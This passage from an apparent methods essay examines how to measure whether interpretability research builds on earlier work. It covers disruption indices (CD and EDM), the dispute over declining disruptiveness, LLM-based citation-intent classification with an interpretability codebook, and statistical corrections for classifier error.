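A sceptic could object that recovering these sources lets in work that nobody has reviewed. Anyone can publish a post, and a community whose members constantly link to one another's posts could look highly cumulative without having learned much. Anthropic asks readers to treat its updates like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting. *An Alignment Journal*, written by the organisers of a planned journal for alignment research, argues that forums generally avoid the slowness of journals but give up quality certification.

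The network should include unreviewed posts because the aim is to measure dependence rather than quality, and some important papers depend on such posts. Templeton and colleagues describe only briefly how they trained their sparse autoencoders and refer readers to the April 2024 update for the details. That update changed the penalty that keeps few features active at once, which the team believed was its most important improvement since its previous paper. It also gives default settings for the learning rate, the number of training steps and the strength of the penalty. Without the update, the network would be missing the step between two of the field's best-known papers.

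In that case, though, a team was building on its own note. References from other groups are better evidence that the field as a whole builds on informal work. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* and *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* both contain several such references, but to substantial research articles on the Thread rather than to rough notes or forum posts. The case for including the Thread's main papers is therefore much stronger than the case for including every post on LessWrong.

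Software engineering has accepted unreviewed sources too. A review cited in *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) found that about one in five of the field's secondary studies, which summarise other research, use material such as blogs and technical reports. Peer review is also an imperfect filter, as the contradictory papers by Chughtai et al. and Stander et al. showed.

One compromise is to include a post only if a later paper cites it. This works for measuring how much papers draw on earlier research, because a post that no paper cites can't affect the answer. Measuring how much of the informal literature gets used requires every post that meets the written definition, cited or not, because leaving out the ignored posts would inflate the result. In both cases, it makes sense to label each work as reviewed, unreviewed or explicitly preliminary, and to report the results with and without the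 unreviewed work, so that readers can see whether the field looks cumulative only when forum posts are included.

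## Scoring papers as disruptive or consolidating

The CD index is meant to show, from citations alone, whether a paper added to earlier work or displaced it. A researcher picks a focal paper, finds the later papers that cite it, and checks whether they also cite the works in its reference list. If they do, the older works are still in use and the focal paper counts as consolidating. If they cite the focal paper but not those works, it seems to have replaced its predecessors and counts as disruptive.

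The index comes from the study of patents. In *A Dynamic Network Approach to Breakthrough Innovation*, Funk and Owen-Smith (2012) wanted to distinguish inventions that are cited about equally often but have opposite effects on earlier inventions. As a check, they looked at the patents cited by highly disruptive ones and found that citations to these earlier patents fell by 60% after the disruptive patent came out. Patents suit this kind of measurement because an examiner reviews the citations, and applicants weaken their patent if they cite irrelevant ones and can lose it if they omit relevant ones. Few reviewers of machine-learning papers check reference lists as strictly as patent examiners do.

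### Calculating the score

Three counts go into the CD index:

- Ni is the number of later papers that cite the focal paper but none of its references.
- Nj is the number that cite the focal paper and at least one of its references.
- Nk is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the focal paper.

The formula is

CD = (Ni − Nj) / (Ni + Nj + Nk).

A paper's disruption score is an average over later papers that cite it, its references, or both. A later paper counts as +1 if it cites only the focal paper, −1 if it cites both the focal paper and its references, and 0 if it cites only the references. The score ranges from −1 (fully consolidating) to 1 (fully disruptive). Analysts often count only citations from the first five years after publication, so that older papers don't get more time to collect them.

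Take an invented interpretability paper. Forty later papers cite only that paper, 50 cite it and at least one of its references, and 110 cite only the references. The score is

(40 − 50) / (40 + 50 + 110) = −0.05,

which is close to neutral and slightly consolidating.

Now suppose that some of the paper's references are forum posts and the citation index drops them. For 30 of the 50 papers that cite both, a forum post was the only reference they shared with the focal paper, so they now seem to cite the focal paper alone. For 66 of the 110, a forum post was their only connection, so they vanish from the calculation. The score becomes

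(70 − 20) / (70 + 20 + 44) ≈ 0.37.

The paper now looks highly disruptive, although nobody's research has changed. For comparison, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025) gives an average score of 0.040 for all papers in its data and 0.131 for papers that won a Nobel Prize. Moving papers from Nj to Ni always raises the score, and shrinking Nk moves any nonzero score further from zero. A paper whose references are all missing scores exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because no later paper can be counted as citing those references. This could easily happen to an article on the Transformer Circuits Thread if an index has a record of the article but not of its references.

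### The problem with Nk

Ni and Nj describe how people use the focal paper, while Nk counts papers that don't cite it. In *A proposal to improve the calculation of the disruption index*, Leibel and Bornmann (2024) find it unclear what Nk is meant to represent. Nk can't change the sign of the score, but it is usually so large that it pushes most scores close to zero.

They also found that the usual calculation mistakenly includes papers that could not have cited the focal paper because they were published before it. Removing these papers from the calculation for a Nobel-winning 1998 paper on neutrinos cut Nk from 4,163 to 2,112 and raised the score from 0.22 to 0.29.

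A single famous reference can dominate the score. Many interpretability papers cite the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Suppose the invented paper cites it, that 30 of the 40 papers in Ni cite it, and that another 20,000 papers cite it without citing the focal paper. Then Ni is 10, Nj is 80 and Nk is 20,110, and the score is about −0.003. This near-zero score mostly reflects the popularity of transformers, so it doesn't show that the paper had no effect on the use of earlier work.

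One variant simply leaves out Nk:

CD without Nk = (Ni − Nj) / (Ni + Nj).

This is easier to interpret, because it depends only on what share of the citing papers also cite a predecessor. It has problems of its own, though. With the transformer paper among the references, the variant gives −0.78, which makes the paper look strongly consolidating because of a reference that has little to do with interpretability. The variant is also more vulnerable to lost references, as the original example shows:

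| Invented example | All references recorded | Forum posts missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ni (focal paper only) | 40 | 70 |
| Nj (both) | 50 | 20 |
| Nk (references only) | 110 | 44 |
| CD index | −0.05 | 0.37 |
| CD without Nk | −0.11 | 0.56 |

The variant also produces many ties, because a paper with three citations can only score −1, −0.33, 0.33 or 1. Both versions treat a later paper that shares one reference with the focal paper the same as one that shares ten. Software such as the Python package *Novelpy* (2022) calculates disruptiveness indicators automatically, so trying several versions takes little effort.

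### A measure that uses the whole network

Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) showed in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* that one citation can move a paper's CD index from one end of the scale to the other. For example, two groups might publish the same discovery, and every later paper might cite both of their papers and nothing older. If neither paper cites the other, both score 1. If one adds a courtesy citation to the other, every later paper now cites both the citing paper and one of its references. Those later papers then count toward Nj instead of Ni, and the citing paper's score drops to −1.

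In 1974, for example, two teams announced the same new particle, the J/ψ meson, in the same journal issue and cited each other. One of the papers scored −0.64, but would have scored 0.80 without those citations. Walter Kohn and Lu Sham's 1965 paper on the electronic structure of materials scored −0.22, but would have scored 0.96 if it had not cited a paper that Kohn had co-written the year before.

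Interpretability is prone to the same effect because research teams often publish series of related papers. If later papers cite a whole series together, every paper after the first will score as consolidating, however much it changed the field.

Kim and colleagues' alternative is the Embedding Disruptiveness Measure, or EDM. A program starts at a paper, moves to one of its references at random, then to one of that work's references, and so on. It does this many times from every paper in the network. From these walks it learns two vectors, or lists of numbers, for each paper. Training pulls the paper's past vector towards the future vectors of works up to five citation steps behind it. It also pulls the paper's future vector towards the past vectors of papers up to five steps ahead. If the later papers still lean on the older works, the two vectors end up pointing in similar directions. The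 score is

EDM = 1 − cos(θ),

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. It is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite, so a higher score means a more disruptive paper.

EDM draws on the whole citation network, so one extra citation barely affects it. Both J/ψ papers ranked in the top 7% on EDM. Kim and colleagues also compared 302 Nobel-winning papers with millions of others, taking citation counts into account. A rise of ten percentile points in EDM was associated with 34% higher odds of being a Nobel paper, while the CD index had no significant association. This is decent evidence that EDM measures something beyond popularity, but that may not be disruption, because the Nobel committee rewards important work, which can be consolidating.

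EDM has a practical drawback for studying change over time. It is trained on the entire network at once, so measuring how disruptive a paper looked in 2023 requires retraining it on the network as it stood in 2023.

### Scores for AI papers

The closest study to a test on interpretability research is *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026), which applied the CD index and EDM to 36,113 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR between 2017 and 2025, including rejected ones. Huang could calculate the CD index for only 35% of the papers and EDM for 62%. The CD scores clustered near 0 and near 1, while the EDM scores spread smoothly around an average of 0.76.

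Much of this is because Huang kept only citations from one ICLR submission to another. An ICLR paper on sparse autoencoders would lose its references to work in the Thread, Distill, ACL and NeurIPS, along with any citations it received from papers at other venues. Many papers are left with one or two recorded citations, which allows only a few possible scores. Recent papers often have none. Of the eight winners of ICLR's best-paper awards in 2024 and 2025, only one had a CD score. The lack of scores for recent papers is a serious limitation in a field growing as fast as interpretability.

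Huang tested how well each measure identified the 739 papers cited most often by ICLR papers, roughly the top 2%. The score is the AUC, the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen highly cited paper above a randomly chosen other paper. Random guessing would score 0.5, while the CD index scored 0.60 and EDM scored 0.83.

This is weaker support for EDM than it sounds, since disruptiveness measures were meant to capture something that citation counts miss. Huang also had the AI model Claude read the titles and abstracts of 50 papers and judge which were disruptive. EDM scored 0.50 against those labels, the same as guessing, and the CD index scored 0.57. But Claude labelled only nine papers disruptive, so this test can't show which measure is better.

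EDM's results also varied a lot from run to run. When Huang used a quarter as many random walks, the AUC fell to between 0.72 and 0.76 in one set of runs and to about 0.60 in another, no better than the CD index. When two runs differed only in their random seed, about 27% of the papers that reached the top tenth in either run reached it in both. EDM may be good enough for comparing averages across hundreds of papers, but a single run is not reliable enough to call a particular interpretability paper disruptive.

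The yearly average of EDM rose and fell by small amounts over the nine years, with no steady decline. It was highest in 2017, at 0.82, and lowest in 2024, at 0.75. Huang's topic model found a cluster of 572 papers on explainable AI, one of the ten largest of 113 clusters, but Huang gave no separate disruptiveness score for it.

EDM gives low scores to important follow-ups. For example, an award-winning 2021 paper that extended a method for generating images scored at the 26th percentile, because later papers stayed close to the work it had extended. Huang was looking for papers that redirect research and considered this a fault. It would be an advantage in a test of whether a field builds on itself, because an influential paper whose successors still draw on its predecessors suggests that the field is cumulative.

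Other studies of AI disagree about the trend. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found a sharp rise in disruptiveness after 2010 among papers from many AI conferences. Papers from industry teams scored 42% higher on average than academic ones, perhaps because companies often propose new neural network designs that make the old ones obsolete. A study of AI patents from 1976 to 2020 found a decline over the last two decades. These studies cover different citation networks, periods and kinds of document, so they don't give interpretability a clear baseline.

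### The dispute over declining disruptiveness

In 2023, Park, Leahey and Funk reported in *Nature* that average CD scores had fallen for decades across almost 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. The dispute that followed matters for interpretability because the errors at issue could create a false trend in any field.

One objection is citation inflation. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, rewrote the CD index as

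CD = (CD without Nk) / (1 + Nk / (Ni + Nj)).

The numerator of this fraction always lies between −1 and 1, but the denominator has no upper limit. As reference lists get longer, more papers cite at least one of the focal paper's references by chance, so Nk grows faster than Ni and Nj. If a hypothetical paper has an Ni of 60 and an Nj of 30, its score is 0.15 when Nk is 110 but only 0.05 when Nk is 510. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020, so the effect is large. Petersen and colleagues supported the argument with simulations and also compared ordinary *PNAS* articles with the journal's longer online-only articles, which differ mainly in having more references.

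The other main objection is that the data is missing references. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that a fault in charting software had left 972,161 papers with a score of exactly 1 out of a graph in the *Nature* paper, though they were still included in the averages. When Holst and colleagues removed scores of exactly 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank for patents. In another database, 97% of papers with this score had no recorded references. Holst and colleagues opened 100 of these papers and found references in 93. Since these faulty records were more common in earlier years, better record-keeping could look like declining disruptiveness.

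In their reply, Park and colleagues still found a decline without these records. When they applied their critics' statistical adjustment to the original data, the average score fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, almost as much as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. They also found that a fifth of the papers they could check in the critics' database were not research. The database included obituaries, editorials and 456 *For Dummies* guides, which naturally have no references. Web of Science, the source of the original data, contained 48 of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had opened, and it had properly recorded the references for 45 of those 48.

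The two sides also disagree about how to interpret a randomly shuffled citation network. Holst and colleagues shuffled the citations while keeping each paper's numbers of references and citations the same, and the average score fell in the shuffled network too. Park and colleagues answered that shuffling leaves Nk almost unchanged, so the score is bound to fall in both networks. When they left out Nk, the score fell in the real network and stayed flat in the shuffled one. But Petersen and colleagues' simulations suggest that citation inflation can lower the score even without Nk.

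Records with no references clearly distort the averages, but they don't seem to explain the whole decline. It is less clear how much of the rest comes from longer reference lists. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of the question, most of which found a decline. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because many of the studies use the same few databases, and Park, Leahey and Funk helped compile the list. A handful of the studies are better evidence because they don't use citations, so missing references can't affect them. They rely instead on the wording of patents or on how often new firms displace old ones.

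Anyone scoring interpretability papers should therefore leave out records with no references and compare papers that are from the same years and have reference lists of similar length. Otherwise, an apparent change in the field may only reflect differences in the papers' reference lists.

### Raising a score without changing the research

Authors can also change their scores by merging, adding or deleting papers on their profiles, as Google Scholar allows. Yang (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Impact the Impact of Your Paper?*, studied how hard it is to find changes that have the desired effect. Yang proved that most versions of this problem are computationally hard, meaning that no known method is guaranteed to solve them quickly when there are many papers. Some versions are easy, such as raising one paper's score to a target below 1 by adding any number of papers.

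The proofs offer little protection in practice, because they concern the hardest cases and a cheat doesn't need a perfect solution. An author can leave a well-known predecessor out of the reference list. Every later paper that cites the focal paper and, among its original references, only that predecessor then moves from Nj to Ni.

Interpretability researchers have little reason to game a score that hardly anyone in the field uses. But a paper can also fail to cite earlier work because its authors don't know about it. If mechanistic interpretability researchers have been rediscovering methods from natural language processing, as their critics complain, those papers can score as highly as real breakthroughs.

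### What the score implies about cumulativeness

A high CD score can mean that a paper disrupts earlier work, or that later researchers depend on earlier work so heavily that they no longer cite it. Leibel and Bornmann describe the first case when they write that a large Ni indicates that the focal paper "disrupts the cumulative progress of science". Because of the second case, averaging the CD scores of all interpretability papers would not reliably measure how cumulative the field is.

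A hypothetical software library implements five earlier methods, and its paper cites all five. A hundred later papers use the library. Ninety cite the library's paper but none of the original methods, and the other ten also cite one of the original methods. Without Nk, the score is (90 − 10) / 100, or 0.8. All hundred papers may be using the earlier methods through the library, even though the score makes those methods look obsolete.

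*Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science* (Meng, Varol and Barabási, 2023) measured a similar effect in physics. The researchers used a program to find 343 topics with a recognisable catchphrase and at least one founding paper, then counted the papers that used the phrase without citing a founding paper. These hidden citations were about as common as ordinary ones, with a ratio of 0.98 to 1. The 1981 paper that introduced cosmic inflation had 8.8 hidden citations for every ordinary one, although the figures for single papers are rough because the method works by topic.

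The chance that a paper mentioning a topic would cite its founding work fell by about 20% over 20 years as the topic aged. Each paper was also less likely to cite the founding work when more papers mentioned the topic. For three of the four topics examined closely, around 60% of the papers with a hidden citation cited a review, book or later extension that did cite the founding work.

Interpretability has its own catchphrases, such as "induction heads" and "superposition". If a later paper extends the 2021 study that described induction heads, other researchers may cite the extension and mention induction heads without citing the original study. The extension then looks disruptive. Nobody has measured how common this is in interpretability. The field is young, which should limit the effect, but its best-known ideas are also the ones its papers discuss most.

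Kim and colleagues found the same problem when they scored more than a million review articles. On the CD index, reviews scored as more disruptive than they would in a randomly shuffled network, even though their purpose is to bring earlier work together. On EDM they scored as less disruptive than in a shuffled network, which fits that purpose better. The exception was an elite physics journal whose reviews scored as disruptive on both measures, probably because physicists cite them in place of the original papers. Surveys of interpretability should be left out of any average or scored separately.

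A paper can also score as disruptive because it corrects a mistake, which is another way of building on earlier work. If it shows that an earlier method gives false results and offers a better one, later researchers have good reason to cite only the new paper.

Low scores are ambiguous too, because researchers often cite predecessors out of habit. An introduction may list five papers on sparse autoencoders in one sentence and never mention them again, yet each citation can add to Nj. Petersen and colleagues note that self-citation and efforts to boost a journal's ranking also increase Nj. A group that always cites its own earlier papers will look consolidating even if its new work uses nothing from them.

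Reference lists may only loosely reflect what researchers relied on. Kim and colleagues found pairs of physics papers that simultaneously reported the same discovery, and compared their past vectors to check whether the two papers in each pair also drew on the same earlier work. A paper's twin was its closest match in only 35.9% of cases. One explanation they offer is that authors choose background references in different ways.

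### Using the index on interpretability

The three counts are more useful than the score. If a researcher reports that 50 of the 90 papers citing a work also cite one of its predecessors, readers know the citation pattern, whereas a score of −0.05 could come from many different patterns. It also helps to count only references on the interpretability list, so that a shared citation of the transformer paper isn't taken as evidence that the field builds on itself. That choice, the length of the citation window and the treatment of forum posts can all change the result, so researchers should report it for every reasonable combination of the three, which is known as a multiverse analysis.

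The index can also help a researcher decide which papers to read. A frequently cited paper with a score near 1 might have replaced its predecessors, absorbed them, or failed to mention them, or its references might be missing from the database. Interpretability has few enough such papers that someone could check each one by hand.

Funk and Owen-Smith's check on patents suggests a more direct test of whether each wave of methods replaces the last. It follows what happens to the older papers instead of scoring the new one. According to Sharkey, for example, the field's second wave began with a 2022 study of superposition. A researcher could list the earlier interpretability papers that the study cites, and match each with a paper of similar age, topic and citation count that it doesn't cite.

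As an invented example, suppose the cited papers received 200 citations in the two years before the study and 180 in the two years after it, while the matched papers went from 200 to 300 because the whole field was growing. If the cited papers had kept pace, they would also have reached 300, so they received 40% fewer citations than expected. Comparing only their own counts before and after would show a drop of 10%.

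A shortfall like that would be good evidence that researchers had moved on from the earlier papers, but it would not show why. They might have found the old methods wrong, started using them through a library, or lost interest. The only way to find out is to read what the later papers say about the earlier ones.

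## Telling citations that build on a work from citations that mention it

Even a small field's papers contain thousands of citations, so reading what each paper says about the work it cites is slow. Researchers have therefore built programs that classify citation intent, the purpose a citation serves in the citing text. The important category for measuring whether research builds on itself is the building-on citation, where the text shows that the citing researchers used, extended or tested the cited work.

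### Labels and context

A citation classifier needs a set of labels and a passage of text. *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues, 2025) uses the two best-known sets of hand-labelled citations. SciCite has about 11,000 citations and three labels: background information, method, and results comparison. ACL-ARC has about 2,000 citations from language-processing papers and six labels: background, motivation, uses, extends, compares or contrasts, and future work.

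Other schemes record the citing authors' attitude. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorted citations into supporting, contrasting and mentioning, roughly the categories of the citation index Scite. These labels are a poor guide to whether one paper builds on another, because a supporting citation might credit a method the citing paper uses or just note a result that agrees with its own, and a contrasting citation might report that a retest found the earlier result wrong or just express a preference for a rival approach.

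Most classifiers read the sentence that contains the citation, and some also read its neighbours. An example from Liu and colleagues shows why the neighbours matter. A paper on merging neural networks cites two studies of sparse autoencoders as evidence that a model's activations break down into separate features. That sentence looks like background on its own, but in the next sentence the paper gives this finding as the motivation for its own method.

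More text doesn't always help. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, tried giving OpenAI's GPT-4 models the whole citing paper, but got their best results from three sentences.

### How accurate the classifiers are

The two main ways to get a language model to classify citations are prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting gives the model definitions of the labels, and perhaps some labelled examples. Fine-tuning trains it further on a large set of labelled examples.

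Koloveas and colleagues tried both with open models of up to 27 billion parameters. Small choices in the prompt made a large difference. Among the top 5% of set-ups on SciCite, 93% presented the labels as a multiple-choice question. Five examples per label usually worked better than one, but ten worked no better than five. *A Large-Scale Dataset and Citation Intent Classification in Turkish with LLMs* (2025) also warns that results depend heavily on the choice of examples and the wording of the instructions.

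The usual score is F1, which combines precision and recall into one number out of 100. Fine-tuning raised the best model's F1 from about 80 to 87 on SciCite and from about 62 to 68 on ACL-ARC. The best earlier results that Koloveas and colleagues found, from systems designed for scientific text, were 89.5 on SciCite and 76.5 on ACL-ARC. The ACL-ARC scores are much lower, and they matter more here because that scheme separates using and extending a work from mentioning it.

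Those were small models, and today's strongest would probably do better, but newer models still make many mistakes. Liu and colleagues had three people label 90 sentences as supporting, contrasting or mentioning, and took the majority label as correct. Gemini 3 Flash matched that label 73% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Flash 60%.

Trišović and colleagues ran the largest study of this kind to find out how many scientists who cite a foundation model (a large pretrained model that others can adapt) also use it. They collected 522,248 papers with 1.43 million citations of such models. They prompted GPT-4.1-mini to pretend to be the paper's author and say whether the author had only referred to the model, used it unchanged ("uses"), or trained it further ("extends").

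Counting every paper that cited a model as a user of it would have overstated use by 160% over five years. The classifier's raw labels reduced that error to 22%, but they overstated further training by 124%.

One reason is that errors pile up when a paper cites the same work many times. Trišović and colleagues counted a paper as using a model if at least one of its citations received that label or the "extends" label. In their hand-checked sample, GPT-4.1-mini gave one of those two labels to 4.6% of background citations. If a paper makes ten background citations and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false label is

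1 − 0.954¹⁰ ≈ 38%.

Missed uses affect the totals less than false positives do, because papers that used a model cited it ten times on average, and about three of those citations showed the use. Trišović and colleagues therefore corrected their totals only for false positives.

An interpretability study would face the same problem with long papers that discuss one method repeatedly. Requiring two building-on labels instead of one would reduce the 38% to about 7%, but would miss papers that state their use of a method only once. No such rule can detect the use of a tool when researchers cite it in the introduction and later use it without citing it again.

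### A codebook for interpretability

None of these schemes quite fits interpretability. SciCite's method label covers the use of a tool or dataset but not of a finding, and much of what interpretability produces is findings. Neither SciCite nor ACL-ARC has a label for retesting a claim. A study of interpretability needs its own codebook, a set of written rules for assigning labels. This one has five labels, and the example sentences are invented:

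| Label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Background | The work provides context, and the study would be the same without it | "Sparse autoencoders have become a popular research tool (Doe, 2023)." |
| Uses | The authors rely on a tool, dataset, dictionary or finding as it stands | "We load the dictionary that Doe (2023) released and look for features that respond to dates." |
| Extends | The authors change a method or add to a finding | "We change the penalty in Doe (2023) so that it no longer understates how active a feature is." |
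| Tests | The authors check whether a claim holds | "We repeat the experiment of Doe (2023) in a larger model, where removing the circuit has no effect." |
| Compares | The authors only set their results beside those of the work | "Our probe is more accurate than that of Doe (2023)." |

Uses, extends and tests count as building on a work. Background and compares don't.

The codebook also needs rules for hard cases. If one sentence cites five papers, each citation gets its own label. If a paper introduces a method designed to fix a fault that the cited paper reported, the citation counts as "extends". If a paper criticizes earlier research but the criticism has no effect on the new study, the citation counts as "background".

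Baselines are the hardest case to classify. They are older methods that researchers run to compare scores with their own. Almost every paper in benchmark-driven fields has baselines, so counting them as building on earlier work would make those fields look cumulative just because including baselines is customary. But running an old method takes effort and can expose its faults, which is a reason to count it. It makes sense to classify baselines as "compares" and report the building-on rate with and without them.

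Before anyone runs a classifier, two people should independently label the same hundred or so citations, compare their answers and rewrite the rules that caused disagreements. If people can't apply a rule consistently, there is no correct answer to check the classifier against.

An alternative is to have a language model read the whole paper and name the works that mattered most. *Sci-Reasoning* (2026) used GPT-5 to do this for 3,819 AI papers. The model looked for phrases such as "building upon", counted how often each work came up, and picked the five to ten most important predecessors. This can show which works a paper depends on, but not how much a field builds on earlier work, because the model has to pick at least five predecessors for every paper. A researcher could still measure what share of an interpretability paper's chosen predecessors are interpretability papers.

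Longer readings also give the model more room to interpret. Simons (2026), in *Scaling In, Not Up?*, had GPT-5 interpret one footnote from a 1975 paper 90 times, with different prompts. The model was very consistent when it only had to label the footnote from the citing text. When it read both papers and explained the footnote's purpose, the wording of the prompt affected its answers. Compared with a sociologist's 1977 reading, these answers more often treated the footnote as placing the paper in a line of research and less often as a rebuke. One footnote is weak evidence of a general bias, but such a bias would make a field look more harmonious than it is.

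Every text-based method also depends on what authors chose to write down. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) is asking researchers directly which earlier works inspired their papers, on the grounds that a finished paper can't fully record this. Asking researchers the same question about a few dozen interpretability papers they wrote would show how often the labels miss earlier work that a paper built on.

### Correcting a rate for the classifier's mistakes

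The share of citations that the classifier labels as building on earlier work usually differs from the true share, even if the classifier is fairly good. The size of the error depends on the classifier's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity (also called recall) is the share of citations that do build on earlier work that the classifier finds. Specificity is the share of all other citations that it correctly rejects.

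Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

As an invented example, suppose a classifier labels 600 of 2,000 interpretability citations, or 30%, as building on the cited work. Its sensitivity is 0.75 and its specificity is 0.85. The true rate is

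(0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.60 = 25%.

Working forwards gives the same answer. If 500 of the citations build on the cited work, the classifier finds 375 of them. It also wrongly labels 15% of the other 1,500, or 225, as building on the cited work, which brings the total it labels that way to 600.

Now suppose the specificity is only 0.75. The same 30% then implies a true rate of

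(0.30 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.50 = 10%.

Only 200 citations build on the cited work, and the classifier finds 150 of them. The other 450 citations it labels as building on the work are false positives. A modest fall in specificity produces this many because most citations do not build on the cited work, and each of those can be mislabeled. With the original error rates, the raw figure is too high whenever the true rate is below 37.5%.

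Sensitivity and specificity are estimates from a hand-labelled sample. Suppose people label 400 randomly chosen citations and find that 100 build on the cited work. If the classifier has the original error rates on this sample, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 31% for the true rate, no matter how many citations the classifier labels.

In this example, the classifier makes the estimate worse. The 400 hand labels alone give a rate of 25%, with an interval of about 21% to 29%. A different method, PPI++, starts from the hand-labelled rate and adjusts it using the classifier's labels. That would narrow the interval slightly, to between 21.5% and 28.5%. A few hundred careful human labels may therefore be enough to estimate a single overall rate.

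Classifiers are more useful when a researcher needs a label for every citation, for example to link building-on citations into chains. They also save work if one hand-labelled sample can be used for many fields or years. But reusing the sample is only safe if the classifier makes the same mistakes in all of them.

### Why each field needs its own error rates

A classifier's error rates often vary with what it is classifying. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied AI judges that marked two models' answers to exam questions. One measure of a judge's quality is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Fiedler also found a case where correcting both models' results with the same error rates put the wrong model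 ahead, with high apparent confidence.

The same thing could happen in a comparison between interpretability and, say, machine translation. In this invented example, the classifier has a lower specificity on translation papers, perhaps because their authors often write "following Doe (2023)" about routine settings:

| | Interpretability | Machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as building on | 30% | 33% |
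| Sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Corrected with the field's own error rates | 25% | 16% |
| Corrected with interpretability's error rates | 25% | 30% |

Interpretability is actually well ahead, but someone who measured the error rates only on interpretability papers and used them to correct both fields' labels would report that translation was ahead. This shared correction is even more misleading than the raw labels because it widens translation's apparent lead from three percentage points to five.

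*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the same correction to estimate how often reviewers made similar points, with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The hand-labelled pairs all involved AI reviews, so the study had to assume that these error rates also held for pairs of human reviews. It describes this assumption as plausible but untested.

Anyone comparing fields should therefore hand-label a random sample of citations from each field and report the classifier's sensitivity and specificity on each sample. If the classifier does little better than guessing in one field, no formula can correct the comparison for its errors, and the hand labels would be a better basis for it.

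### When language models write the citations

Error rates can also change from year to year, because authors increasingly write with the help of language models. To test how this might affect citations, Liu and colleagues took 1,746 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2025 and removed the sentences that contained citations, one at a time. They asked six language models to fill each gap with a new sentence and suitable references, using the paper's title, the section heading and the sentences on either side.

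The models were less critical than the human authors. In the original papers, 19% of citations were contrasting, compared with 11% to 17% in the models' versions. Five of the six models also wrote a larger share of supporting citations than the humans did. The share was 41% for GPT-5.1 and 21% for the humans. When the original citation was contrasting, the models replaced it with a supporting one 12% to 31% of the time.

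The difference is unlikely to be specific to one classifier, because a second AI judge and the human annotators also found fewer contrasting citations. The annotators compared original sentences with GPT-5.1's versions, and by majority vote the contrasting share fell from 26% to 18% while the supporting share rose from 37% to 55%.

The models' contrasting citations went to papers 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the ones humans chose. Humans cited themselves or a direct co-author in 7% to 10% of cases, while the models did so in less than 2%.

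If authors let language models write the sentences that cite other work, the citations' labels will change even if the research stays the same. Papers would seem to correct the field's errors less often, agree with each other more, and depend less on their authors' own earlier work. That last change could look like a healthy spread of ideas between groups.

Liu and colleagues did not measure this drift in published papers. Their models had to predict what was missing from an incomplete paper, whereas an author who asks a model to polish a paragraph has already decided what to cite and why. The effect in published papers is probably smaller, and it may change as models improve.

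The codebook's labels should drift less than labels for attitude. A writing assistant can turn a criticism into a compliment, but authors who loaded someone else's dictionary will normally still have to say so. "Tests" is the most vulnerable of the building-on labels, because a softened account of a failed retest could read like background. Before interpreting any trend, it is safest to hand-label a sample from every year and check whether the error rates have changed.

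### How researchers cited interpretability from 2018 to 2023

Mosbach and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of how researchers cite interpretability work. It covers papers at ACL and EMNLP from 2018 to 2023, so it largely predates the wave of research on sparse autoencoders. It also leaves out papers that appeared only at machine-learning conferences or on blogs, unless they cite or are cited by other papers in its citation network.

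Only 9,248 of the 185,384 papers in their network came from the two conferences. To sort the rest, they trained a classifier to predict a paper's conference track from its title and abstract. Its F1 was 0.61 across 12 categories, though many of its mistakes were understandable because a paper can often fit more than one track.

The classifier has low recall for interpretability papers, so some of what the study counts as influence on other fields may be interpretability researchers building on one another's work. Mosbach and colleagues checked the classifier against 556 papers they had labelled themselves, and their figures imply that all 68 of its mistakes were interpretability papers it had placed in other tracks.

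Two of the study's measures use only the pattern of citations. One is the citation success index, which produced the 57.1% figure for interpretability against machine translation. It compares randomly chosen papers, so a few famous ones can't determine the result. In 2023, only the tracks on ethics and large language models did better than interpretability on this index.

The other measure, betweenness centrality, is based on how often a paper lies on the shortest path between two other papers in the network. Interpretability papers had the second-highest median of any track, behind papers on large language models, which suggests that they connect different parts of language-processing research. But neither measure distinguishes citations that build on a paper from citations that only mention it.

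To tell citations that build on a work from those that only mention it, Mosbach and colleagues used Semantic Scholar's intent labels, which classify citations as background, methods or results. Researchers cited the most influential interpretability papers mainly as background, less often for their methods, and least often to compare results. The most-cited papers overall, many of which introduced popular datasets and models, were cited mainly for their methods.

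The labels have the same gap as SciCite's, so they can't show that people mention interpretability research without using it. Engineers who redesign a training method because of an interpretability finding have used that finding, but the closest label for their citation may still be background. Datasets don't have this problem, because using one clearly counts as a method. Mosbach and colleagues also didn't correct the shares for the classifier's errors.

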